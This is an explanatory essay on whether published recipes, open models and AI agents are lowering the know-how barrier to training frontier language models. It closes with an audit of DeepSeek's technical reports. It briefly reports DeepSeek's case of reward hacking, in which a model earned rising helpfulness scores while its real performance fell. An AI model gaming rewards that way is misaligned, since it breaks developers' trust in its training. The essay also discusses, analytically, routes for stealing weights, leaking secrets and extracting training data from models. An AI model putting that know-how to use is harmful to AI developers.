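# Are Open Training Recipes and AI Coding Assistance Lowering the Know-How Barrier to Frontier AI Training?

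## What a training run needs that model weights do not contain

The know-how barrier to frontier AI training is what a team would still lack if it had enough money, chips and data to train a model as capable as the best in the world. These frontier models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous quantities of it and that companies then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A model's weights store what it has learned as a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts a little at a time. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and train it further.

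A copy of a model's weights takes little to store and run compared with what it took to train the model. The largest models have about a trillion weights, which fill two terabytes of disk at two bytes each (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*). According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, a thief would need only two things besides the weights, the model's architecture (the arrangement of its parts) and computing power to run it. RAND priced that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Producing the same weights from scratch takes thousands of chip-years, a vast body of text and the algorithmic improvements that went into the original. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

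Running a model is a different task from training a more capable successor. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief would learn little about AI research from the weights, because they reveal the architecture "but not much else". He calls the post hastily written, and adds that an attacker able to take the weights has probably taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. So the claim that stolen weights are insufficient applies to a thief who has only the weights, and a real thief may have more. The weights-only case still matters, if only because anyone can legally be in that position. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for download but often keep the training data and code private.

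### The stages of a run

Engineers call the full set of choices behind a model (data, architecture, training settings, order of steps and software) its recipe. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers work through these choices in overlapping stages that require different amounts of data, labour and computing power, and different developers sometimes handle different stages. Hugging Face, a company that hosts and builds open models, published a detailed practitioners' account, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), after training SmolLM3, a model with three billion weights. SmolLM3 is much smaller than frontier models, so the playbook is better evidence of how teams make choices than of what happens in the largest computing clusters.

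Data preparation comes first. Developers gather text from across the internet, delete duplicates, filter out harmful material, balance topics and sources, and pay people to label some of the examples by hand. Hugging Face ranks this work as by far the most influential part of training. Developers need to know which data makes a better model, and common sense is a poor guide. For example, scientific papers do little for a model and can even hurt a small one because their style is so narrow and specialised, even though they seem like ideal training text.

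Nobody can work out by reasoning alone which architecture, settings and data mix will serve best, so teams run ablations, small training runs that change one thing and compare the result with a baseline. Hugging Face's rule, which it calls derisking, is never to change anything unless a test has shown a benefit. No team can test everything, because the parts interact, and some promising results from small trials do not hold at full scale. The skill is therefore largely in choosing which experiments to run. Most teams also start from an existing design. Alibaba's Qwen team started from the architecture of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot AI built Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek-V3. A borrowed design reflects the results of thousands of earlier experiments but does not include the experiments themselves, so the borrower may not know why a part is there or when it is safe to change.

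Pretraining, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of data, takes so much computing power that a frontier team runs it on a cluster, thousands of accelerators (chips, such as GPUs, that do the arithmetic) working as one machine. When something goes wrong, the team has to notice, decide whether the fault lies in the data, the code or the hardware, and restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole training state. Hugging Face mentions sudden spikes in the model's error, debugging at two in the morning, and a subtle bug in the code that splits the calculation across chips. It restarted one run after a trillion tokens; SmolLM3's training took 11 trillion in all. It complains that published papers "only show what worked".

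Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour with much smaller and more carefully chosen data. OLMo 2 is a fully open model, meaning that its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, published its data and training details along with the weights. The institute post-trained it in three steps, using 939,000 worked examples, then 378,000 samples for training on preferences between answers, then 29,900 problems whose answers a program could check, with a reward for getting them right. The know-how is in writing and selecting this material, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes such data as a significant competitive asset.

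All of this work depends on evaluation. An ablation is of little use if the test cannot distinguish two designs early in training, so a team needs quick measurements that still predict how the finished model will perform.

Hugging Face calls model training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team that trains a model every quarter improves much faster than one that trains a model every year. It also thinks that two or three people with enough computing power could probably pretrain a model like Llama 3 today. If that is right, few people have the know-how, but a rival would need only a handful of them. The estimate excludes post-training and other specialities, and Hugging Face would add a few people for each.

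### What a weights file shows

A weights file reveals most of a model's architecture. In safetensors, a common format, the file opens with a header that lists the name, number type and shape of every tensor (a block of numbers), according to the format's documentation on docs.rs. An engineer can use the header to count the layers, measure their width and usually tell from the names what each tensor does. The header does not specify operations that have no stored numbers, such as the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to its intermediate results.

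Estimates of how long that gap would delay a thief are guesses. In a forum thread, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one contributor thought that a thief could try the standard activation functions in turn and keep whichever scored best. Another estimated that rebuilding a running model would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how many new features the design contained, and recalled that getting Google's Gemma to work properly took a decent effort even with a paper and a faulty implementation available. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it suggests that the delay depends mainly on how far the stolen model departs from published designs.

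A model's weights file does not record the data mix, how the settings changed over the run, which experiments failed, or what the engineers did when the run broke down. All of these shaped the weights, but they can't necessarily be recovered from them. Researchers have shown that the data mix can be partly recovered.

Barbero and colleagues extracted post-training data from OLMo 2 by prompting it with only the marker that opens a user's turn, which developers introduce only in post-training. They generated a million samples this way and compared each with the published post-training data for similarity in meaning. One sample reproduced an arithmetic question from that data with four of its five answer options changed. The pair scored 0.986 out of 1 for similarity in meaning but 0.699 in a character-by-character comparison. The team estimates that character matching would have undercounted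 the recoverable data by at least a factor of ten. When they trained a base model (one that has had only pretraining) on extracted data, it recovered a meaningful part of the original model's performance.

Morris and colleagues developed a different method, for a thief who has copies of a model from before and after its final training. It measures the direction in which the weights moved between the two versions, then searches a public collection of texts for those that would push the weights the same way. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on 1,000 texts chosen this way reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen texts and 88% for the true data. On a harder task with fourteen categories, it reached 60%, compared with 40% and 88%. The models were small, with at most three billion weights. The method also requires knowing the type of optimiser (the rule that updates the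 weights) and the number of training steps, and someone who copied only the finished model would lack the earlier version needed for the comparison.

Both results concern the small portion of the data used late in training. The pretraining mix of OLMo 2 is 22.4 terabytes uncompressed, some 800 times the size of the 13-billion-weight model that the researchers queried, and too much for the weights to store in full. The weights can reveal some algorithmic innovations, and Banerjee allows that a model trained on its developer's internal documents might repeat their secrets when prompted. Even so, the failed experiments and recovery procedures that a team would want to know about before committing months of cluster time mostly cannot be recovered from the weights.

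### Chips, secrets and skills

A team that has a copied model but cannot make the next one may lack any of three things, each with a different remedy. The first is accelerators, electricity or data, which money and trade can supply and export controls can block. The second is secret knowledge, which someone has written down or could write down but withholds, such as the proportions of a data mix or a training trick that no paper mentions. One leaked document or new employee can supply it. The third is tacit knowledge, which people and teams have without having written it down, and which newcomers pick up by doing the work or by working beside those who can. The know-how barrier consists of secret and tacit knowledge together. RAND's more recent *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes the ability to use a particular model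 from the capacity to build frontier models.

The sociologist Harry Collins began studying tacit knowledge in the early 1970s, among scientists who were learning to build a new kind of laser. He found that this was more like learning a language than collecting separate pieces of information. He divides tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply this division to machine-learning code, which makes the three kinds easier to see in training.

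Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but the person who has it may be guarding a secret or may not realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, a machine learning paper may not mention that one component comes from an earlier paper with a small alteration, because its writers assume that readers know the earlier work. Anyone with the earlier code can fill the gap. Collins counts deliberate secrets as relational tacit knowledge. For frontier training it is more useful to separate them, because a company can choose to keep a secret, whereas an accidental omission may be fixed as soon as an outsider asks the right question.

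Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill that a person cannot put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle. Training a model involves little bodily skill, but Li and colleagues stretch the term to cover decisions that a person can settle only by running the code and watching it. Their example is judging from the training logs whether an implementation is correct. An experienced engineer can tell from the error curve early in a run that something is wrong. A beginner may waste several runs before noticing the problem, and each run is expensive on a large cluster.

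Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual. The Chicago Reference summary of Collins's book gives the example of knowing how to cycle in traffic. Li and colleagues' example is the standard ways of preparing data, which they think a program can infer from many public codebases. By Collins's definition that looks more like relational knowledge, since he reserves "collective" for knowledge that no one can yet foresee how to put into words. His example of a master baker fits training better. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may fall short and still be acceptable. Hugging Face's derisking rule requires similar judgement, because a change passes if it helps without hurting performance "beyond your acceptable limits", and the team has to decide what those limits are.

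The division affects whether the barrier can fall. Better documents remove relational gaps. Inexpensive and plentiful practice could reduce the somatic part, whether the practice is done by people or by AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, such as writing and running code). If Collins is right, only membership of a working community supplies the collective part, so a team has to hire people or spend years training models to get it.

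### Two ways to a successor

Someone with a copy of a model's weights can try to get a better model by training those weights further or by starting a new run from scratch. As a rough guide, Hugging Face says that training an existing model on another trillion tokens costs far less than training a new one on ten trillion or more.

Developers already routinely train open-weight models further. The software company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 from the open weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor continued the pretraining in three phases on a data mix dominated by code, then applied reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for success at tasks. The project still required know-how. To learn whether the extra pretraining would improve results after reinforcement learning, Cursor ran the same recipe on a smaller Qwen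 model at three levels of computing power, the kind of ablation that Hugging Face recommends. But Cursor did not have to choose an architecture, assemble a general pretraining mix, or keep a cluster going through a full first pretraining run, because Moonshot AI had already done so and the weights contained the results. Composer 2 is also a favourable case, since Moonshot AI consented to the use of Kimi K2.5 and had documented its design.

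Further training can improve a copied model only so far, although nobody has measured the limit. The holder inherits the model's size and architecture and any gaps in its pretraining data, so a much larger model, or one with a new design, will sooner or later need its own training run. The know-how barrier matters far more for that run, because the team must carry out every stage itself and risks wasting the cluster's time. The copied weights help only indirectly. They provide an architecture to follow, and the copied model can generate text for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It might also do some of the engineering, if it is good enough.

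It is therefore harder to tell whether a copied model and what is now public are enough to build a successor with a new training run than by further training the copy. Either answer may be changing. Detailed technical reports, fully open projects, public training software and AI agents could each be lowering the know-how barrier, while larger clusters and tighter secrecy could be raising it.

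## Arguments that the barrier is falling and arguments that it is rising

Most arguments that the know-how barrier is falling are compatible with most arguments that it is rising, because the former are about training last year's models and the latter are about training next year's. Outsiders may master a method only after the leading labs have moved on to another.

### How know-how spreads

Until a few years ago, researchers published most of the main methods. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this point in 2024 in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. The basic idea of training a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on internet text and making it ever larger was public, and so were many of the details that made training efficient. He thinks this is why a number of companies have fairly good models. Less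 formal writing also spreads know-how. Alessio Fanelli and Shawn Wang, who host the podcast Latent Space, discussed on ChinaTalk how the "secret sauce" of the top laboratories ends up in newsletters, and why a gap between closed and open models will probably remain.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) as open source in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. These figures count models, not published recipes, so they are weak evidence about know-how.

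The argument from writing depends on engineers finding time to write and including what a newcomer needs. According to *Hivemind* (2026), which proposes an AI system for sharing knowledge inside companies, most tacit knowledge in workplaces goes unshared because people are too busy to explain what they know and because technical or remote workplaces have few informal conversations, rather than because people conceal it. A laboratory that adopted such a system would have more of its know-how in writing but would keep that writing secret, although documents leak more easily than skills do.

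Software spreads know-how without anyone having to explain it. A team that downloads a training library gets fixes for faults that other people ran into, even if nobody on the team could have diagnosed the faults. This assumes the library works at the scale the team needs, and its developers can fix only the faults they have encountered.

Staff know things that nobody has put into documents or code. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law can restrict specific information but do not stop expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, Romeo Dean (2025) estimated that around 1,000 employees had broad access to the important insights and could probably reproduce them from memory. One person can reproduce only what they remember, not a team's collective judgement.

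### What RAND's experts thought would leak

For a RAND report published in July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how laboratories lose "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. Ten experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, ten contributed remotely, and the team interviewed eight experts individually. The experts rated how feasible various routes of theft or leakage would be for five classes of adversary, from an amateur with $1,000 to a state operation with up to $1 billion.

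Four properties determine how easily an insight leaks. Small insights are the hardest to protect, because one person can memorise a few lines of pseudocode but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. An insight is also more exposed if many employees need it for their work, or if it exists in several places, such as documents, code and people's heads. Outsiders can sometimes infer an insight from the product, as they did with the idea of reasoning models, but a subtle training trick may not be detectable that way. The team found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. For example, attention, the mechanism at the centre of the transformer, is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

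A stolen insight can also stay useful for longer than a stolen model. Stolen weights give a thief a model to run immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. The RAND report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained this method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they went on to train.

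The recipient of a leaked insight needs enough computing power, data and engineering talent to use it, although one who lacks them might sell it to someone better equipped. The need for talent limits how far a leak can lower the know-how barrier, because the recipient must already have the tacit knowledge to make the leaked secret work.

The experts consistently treated human channels as the greatest threat, including bribery, recruitment, and conversations at conferences or parties in which an employee unknowingly reveals something. They thought even amateurs could use some routes, such as former employees and exposed passwords. Most of the experts came from security. Three specialised in human-intelligence attacks and only one had expertise in AI research, which may have influenced the ranking. Their ratings are good evidence that laboratories struggle to keep secrets, but weak evidence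 that outsiders can catch up, because the experts judged whether an insight would get out, not whether its recipient could use it to train a frontier model.

### Why the next run may be harder

Some faults appear only in large training runs. The chips training a model must repeatedly add together their separate results, and engineers often store numbers in a 16-bit format to save time and memory. If a program adds ones in this format, one at a time, the total gets stuck at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. A count across 1,000 chips would be correct, but a count across 10,000 would be about five times too small. *Distillation Remains Unstoppable, Threatening Frontier Moats*, an unsigned summary, describes a fault of this kind and claims that it held up GPT-4 at first. The claim about GPT-4 is hearsay, though anyone can check the arithmetic. The summary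 argues more broadly that new numerical faults keep appearing as clusters grow.

Once engineers understand such a fault, they can usually avoid it, in this case by adding the numbers in a wider format. New faults therefore mainly hold back teams that train at a scale nobody has publicly described. A team that only wants to match an older model can stay below that scale.

Some writers compare frontier training to building nuclear weapons, because the principles of the bomb have been public for decades, yet only a handful of states have one. *Classified frontier* (2026), a blog post, uses this comparison to call the creation of frontier weights "viscous", because it requires hundreds of thousands of chips, proprietary data pipelines and engineering talent. Of these, only the pipelines and the talent belong to the know-how barrier. States without the bomb also lack the materials, so the comparison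 can't be used to distinguish a shortage of know-how from a shortage of supplies.

The other reason to expect the barrier to rise is secrecy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that developers increasingly keep their algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies usually limit what they disclose about how they acquire and process training data. *Model Maker Moats*, an essay on a personal website, argues that data is a stronger barrier than algorithms because no single person can leak trillions of tokens, though a rival can recover some of the data's value by distillation.

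Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that this secrecy would open a wide gap between the leading laboratories and everyone else, equivalent to 10 to 100 times as much computing power, unless the secrets leaked. He thought companies could keep them, because trading firms protect strategies that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. Dean was less hopeful. He pointed out that a thief needs to take only about 1 kilobyte a month to get the most important secrets, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. (He described this as a millionfold difference, but his figures give two billion.) He wrote that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough.

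By 2026 the gap looked narrow, at least in test scores. *Moats are still shallow, stakes are much higher*, an opinion piece in Times Higher Education, cites Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This does not refute Aschenbrenner's prediction, which assumed that the secrets would stay secret. Similar scores could mean that know-how had spread, through leaks or independent discovery, or only that outsiders had trained on the leading models' outputs.

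Effective secrecy would probably also slow a laboratory's development of new methods. RAND's stricter levels of protection, which would make methods harder to copy, include separate compartments for each line of research, limits on travel and a ban on remote work.

### A fixed target and a moving one

Reproducing last year's model can become easier even as building next year's becomes harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two trends that show how. Measurements on language models from 2012 to 2023 found that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. Developers have also increased the computing power of frontier training runs about fivefold each year. If both trends continue for another year, matching today's best model will take a third of the original computing power, while the new frontier run will take five times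 the original, or fifteen times as much as the imitation. The imitator can use a smaller cluster, and other teams have already solved many of the problems of training at that scale. It gets the full saving only if the better algorithms are public.

One measure that helps separate the two targets is the age, in months, of the newest frontier practice that an outside team can reproduce from public material. Suppose this age was 18 months in January 2025, so the team could reproduce what the leaders were doing in July 2023. If the age had fallen to 12 months by December 2025, the team would be able to reproduce the practice of December 2024. Public know-how would have advanced 17 months in 11, which is the time that passed plus the 6-month fall in the age.

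The figures in this example and in the table are invented to illustrate the measure.

| Age at the start | Age 11 months later | Advance of public know-how |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 11 months |
| 18 months | 22 months | 7 months |
| 18 months | 29 months | none |

In the third row, public know-how advances by seven months, so outsiders can reproduce models they couldn't before. But they also end up four months further behind the frontier. The advance would worry someone concerned about the spread of a particular dangerous capability, because that capability is a fixed target. To judge whether a rival could take the lead, the age is more relevant.

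The measure has three weaknesses. Only insiders know exactly what current frontier practice is, so outsiders can often work out the age only in retrospect. The age also depends on who is trying to reproduce the work, since a document that suffices for an experienced team may leave beginners stuck. Finally, the age can fall without outsiders catching up. If the leaders doubled their pace and outsiders stayed the same number of discoveries behind, it would halve.

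Insights also differ in what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call shelf life, with some giving an advantage for only weeks and others for years. In his forecast, Dean defines the secrets worth guarding as the ten most useful kilobytes of text or code from the past month, and counts a company as secure if an attacker gets no more than one of those kilobytes. By that definition, a complete recipe from last year is not worth guarding, although it might be exactly what a new team needs to train its first large model.

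### What AI agents would change

An agent that can write training code, read the logs and diagnose a failed run might give a new team some of the experience it lacks. Two writers who see little value in stolen weights make an exception for a model that can do research. Banerjee imagines a laboratory whose unreleased model makes its research five times faster, and argues that a country that stole the model could speed up its own research by the same factor. Aschenbrenner thinks that stealing GPT-4 "without the underlying recipe" would not have helped China much, but that stealing an automated AI researcher would erase any American lead. AI 2027 describes a scenario in which China, about six months behind, steals the leading American company's best model in early 2027. These arguments assume that the thief has enough chips to run many copies of the model and to carry out the experiments those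 copies propose.

In the forum thread *se gyges response to ai 2027*, the critic se gyges rejects the AI 2027 scenario's claim that coding assistants would soon make research 50% faster. The critic argues that an engineer can already stop a failed experiment with a line of code and queue the next ones, so it is unclear what a language model would add. The thread concerns the assistants of 2025, and agents have since become much more capable, but faster coding still does not shorten the time a cluster needs to run an experiment. The critic also thinks the scenario puts too much weight on computing power, arguing that if it were always decisive, Meta's Llama 4 would be an excellent model and few people would have heard of DeepSeek. The comparison suggests that know-how is a real barrier, since Meta could not overcome it just by spending more, but also that a smaller company can acquire it.

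An AI agent's lack of tacit knowledge limits what it can contribute. *Correctness, confidence, and context* (2026), a paper on software quality, points out that information an AI tool cannot access, such as the purpose behind a design or a project's oral history, cannot affect its results. An agent might try to infer the missing reasons from what engineers did, but *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) explains that this often fails because many explanations fit any limited set of observations. For example, engineers might have chosen an odd setting in a published configuration file after careful tests, copied it from an older project, or used it to work around a faulty chip.

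An agent can sometimes do without the original reason by trying the alternatives and keeping whichever works best, though this takes more computing time. To that extent, agents would replace a shortage of know-how with a need for more chips.

The leading laboratories will also have the best agents first, and will use them to advance the frontier. So the effect on the barrier depends on whether agents help newcomers more than they help experienced teams. Newcomers gain more if agents mainly supply competent engineering, since the leaders already have good engineers. But if agents mainly multiply the output of people who know which experiments are worth running, the leaders gain more and their next model becomes harder to match.

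## What published technical reports disclose and what they leave out

When developers release a new model, they often publish a technical report that presents test results and describes how they built the model. That description could substitute for experience an outside team lacks. To judge how far it does, a reader can check whether a competent team could repeat each step of the recipe from the text. A step is disclosed if the report gives the values the team would need, partly disclosed if it describes the method or the categories without the values, and withheld if the developer leaves it out. This audit measures how much a developer discloses, not how accurate the report is, because outsiders can rarely check a report against what happened.

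The Chinese company DeepSeek has published unusually detailed reports. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and described it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek estimated that the computing time to train it cost less than $6 million.

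### How DeepSeek trained V3 cheaply

An ordinary transformer uses all its weights to process every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, so most of its layers contain many small sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. In each of these layers, a router scores 256 experts for each token and picks the best eight, and one additional expert processes every token. Only 37 billion of V3's weights are active for any one token, so training takes far less arithmetic than it would for an ordinary transformer of the same size.

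The experts have to share the work evenly, or some chips will sit idle while others fall behind. Developers usually penalise the model for uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert *i* a bias *b<sub>i</sub>* and selects the eight experts with the highest *s<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the router's score. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. The bias affects only which experts are chosen, and the original score still sets how much each one contributes. DeepSeek even reports that it froze the biases for the last 500 billion tokens.

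V3 also compresses the information its attention mechanism stores about earlier tokens. With V3's 128 attention heads of 128 numbers each, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576 and reconstructs the rest when needed. This saves memory mainly when people use the model, and a similar compression saves some during training.

Little of this architecture was new. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020 and that DeepSeek had published its own version in January 2024. The report's larger contribution was to explain the engineering.

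For example, DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process than the usual 16-bit ones but cover a narrow range of values. An extreme value can ruin the precision of all the numbers that share its scale, so DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups to limit the effect to one group. It also found that its chips, Nvidia H800s, keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up the products of 8-bit numbers. In a test that added 4,096 products at a time, the error reached nearly 2%. To reduce this error, DeepSeek moved the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. Before using 8-bit arithmetic for V3, it tested the method on two smaller models, trained on about a trillion tokens, and found that their error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

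The other main saving came from scheduling. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so sending tokens to their experts and back took about as long as the computation. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, had each chip compute one piece of work while it transferred data for another. Because links between servers ran at less than a third of the speed of links inside a server, DeepSeek limited each token to four servers, sent it across the slow network once per server, and forwarded it over the fast links from there. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to run these transfers.

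A skilled team could write its own version of this software from the description. But many of the values suit only the H800 and DeepSeek's network, so a team with other chips would have to run its own tests to replace them.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800 accelerators. Each trillion tokens took 180,000 accelerator-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, and the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining took less than two months. DeepSeek estimated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per accelerator-hour. It used the same price in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model built on V3 to reason through problems at length before answering.

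| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, a first version of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

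DeepSeek states that the V3 figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation also omits the costs of salaries, data and buying the cluster. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million. The $78 million that RAND cited for GPT-4 may cover different costs, so the ratio between the two figures is not a reliable measure of DeepSeek's efficiency.

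The two reports mention some of the work that the totals exclude, such as the 8-bit tests on smaller models. DeepSeek also prepared for R1 with experiments on a model of about 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips, and scaled up only when the results looked promising. V3's post-training used outputs from an R1-series model, and the V3 total excludes the cost of making that model.

Repeating the V3 run would cost roughly $5.6 million for a team that already knew every setting and made no mistakes. DeepSeek learned those settings through experiments that the figure excludes. A report lowers the know-how barrier to the extent that it saves other teams from paying to repeat those experiments.

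### What the R1 report adds

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, without first showing it any worked solutions. It gave the model questions in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and, separately, for following a set format. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

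The training method, called GRPO, has the model write 16 answers to each question and compares them with each other. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO doesn't need the second model, usually of similar size, that an older method called PPO uses to predict the rewards.

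DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO on a smaller model. PPO did considerably worse with one of its settings at 0.95, the default in most open-source versions, but came close to GRPO once DeepSeek changed the setting to 1.0. A newcomer who trusted the default might have concluded that PPO was a poor method. Knowing to change the setting is relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and a single published sentence is enough to pass it on.

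DeepSeek later expanded the report with long supplements on software, data, settings and cost. They describe the four modules of the reinforcement learning software, which generate answers, run the models that judge them, check answers by rule, and update the weights. The rule-based checks are slow, so the software runs them alongside other work to avoid leaving the chips idle.

The supplements also break down the training questions by type: 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles, and 66,000 general requests whose answers other models judge. The original tests for thousands of programming problems from two competition websites were not public, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated new ones. It discarded any test that known correct solutions failed and kept those that exposed incorrect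 solutions. DeepSeek also published the instructions it gave the model, so another team could copy the procedure almost step by step.

DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero's training data do not match. It trained the model for 10,400 steps with 32 questions each, or about 333,000 questions counting repeats. It says this is 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions, but the four types that a program can check total only 80,000. DeepSeek may have used more questions for R1-Zero than it lists, or it may count passes differently, so anyone repeating the run would have to guess.

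The report also describes setbacks. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the base model again, this time starting with a few thousand readable examples. The readable version scored 59.0% on the AIME after its first round of reinforcement learning, well below R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Later stages raised it to 74.0%, then 78.1%, and finally 79.8%.

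DeepSeek also describes a case of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards without doing what its developers want. When another model scored the answers for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used these helpfulness scores only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

### Instability in V4

DeepSeek's newest report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers two models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as it used for V3. The report explains what changed and refers readers to the V3 report for everything else. The V3 report refers them to the V2 report for minor details, so an outside team has to piece the recipe together from several documents.

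DeepSeek's V4 report gives fewer details of the training schedule than its V3 report did. For V3, DeepSeek gave the starting and final batch sizes (the amount of text the model processes before each weight update) and how many tokens the increase took. For V4, the batch grows "from a small size" that DeepSeek does not specify. V4-Pro also trains with ordinary attention for longer than the smaller model does before switching to a form that uses less compute, but DeepSeek does not say how much longer.

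DeepSeek discloses more about what went wrong. It reported that V3's training had no rollbacks and no unrecoverable spikes in the model's error. That claim covers only the model's error, and the V3 report has no section on failing chips or network links, though a run of that length on 2,048 accelerators almost certainly had some. V4's training had repeated spikes, which returned even after the team went back to earlier checkpoints. The team traced them to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, and the router seemed to make those values worse.

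Two fixes worked. One limits certain values inside the experts to between −10 and 10. The other, anticipatory routing, chooses the experts for each batch of text using the model's weights from some steps earlier, while the rest of the calculation uses the current weights. This breaks the cycle in which extreme values and routing decisions reinforce each other. Anticipatory routing adds about 20% to the training time, so the software turns it on only after a spike, rolls training back a short way, and later returns to normal training.

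DeepSeek admits that it does not fully understand why either fix works. A team can copy the fixes without that explanation, but a team whose design differs from V4 cannot predict whether they will still work. DeepSeek also does not say how many spikes occurred, how much time it lost to them, or which other remedies it tried.

The contrast with V3 fits the argument that larger runs bring new faults. But V4 also has a different optimiser, a different form of attention and new connections between layers, so its size may not be the cause.

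DeepSeek also disclosed that an earlier design for the connections between layers often became numerically unstable when many layers were stacked. It solved this by restricting the matrix that mixes signals between layers. The entries cannot be negative, and every row and column must add up to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the signals. The report also includes a remedy for the kind of rounding fault that supposedly delayed GPT-4. V4's chips exchange some of their results in a 16-bit format to halve the traffic, but each chip adds them up in 32 bits.

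*GLM-5* (2026), a report on another open-weight model, compares the model's test results with those of six others and introduces an internal set of software engineering tasks, CC-Bench-V2. Good scores are evidence that a recipe works, but they do not help anyone repeat it. A developer's internal tests are also part of its know-how.

### An audit of DeepSeek's reports

R1 is V3's base model with further training, so the V3 and R1 reports together describe one complete recipe. The table compares these two reports with the V4 report.

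| Part of the recipe | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1* | *DeepSeek-V4* |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Disclosed, down to layer sizes and numbers of experts | Disclosed, with unchanged details left to the V3 report |
| Schedule | Disclosed, including each change in learning rate and batch size for V3 | Partly disclosed; the lengths of some stages are missing |
| Infrastructure | Partly disclosed; cluster size and methods, but no section on hardware failures | At least partly disclosed; methods described at length |
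| Data composition | Pretraining proportions withheld; post-training data counted by type | Pretraining proportions withheld; categories named |
| Failed experiments | Partly disclosed; reward hacking, a drop in scores, a few ablations | Partly disclosed; spikes and two fixes, but not their number or cost |
| Post-training environments | Partly disclosed; question types, reward rules and sample instructions | At least partly disclosed; training stages described |

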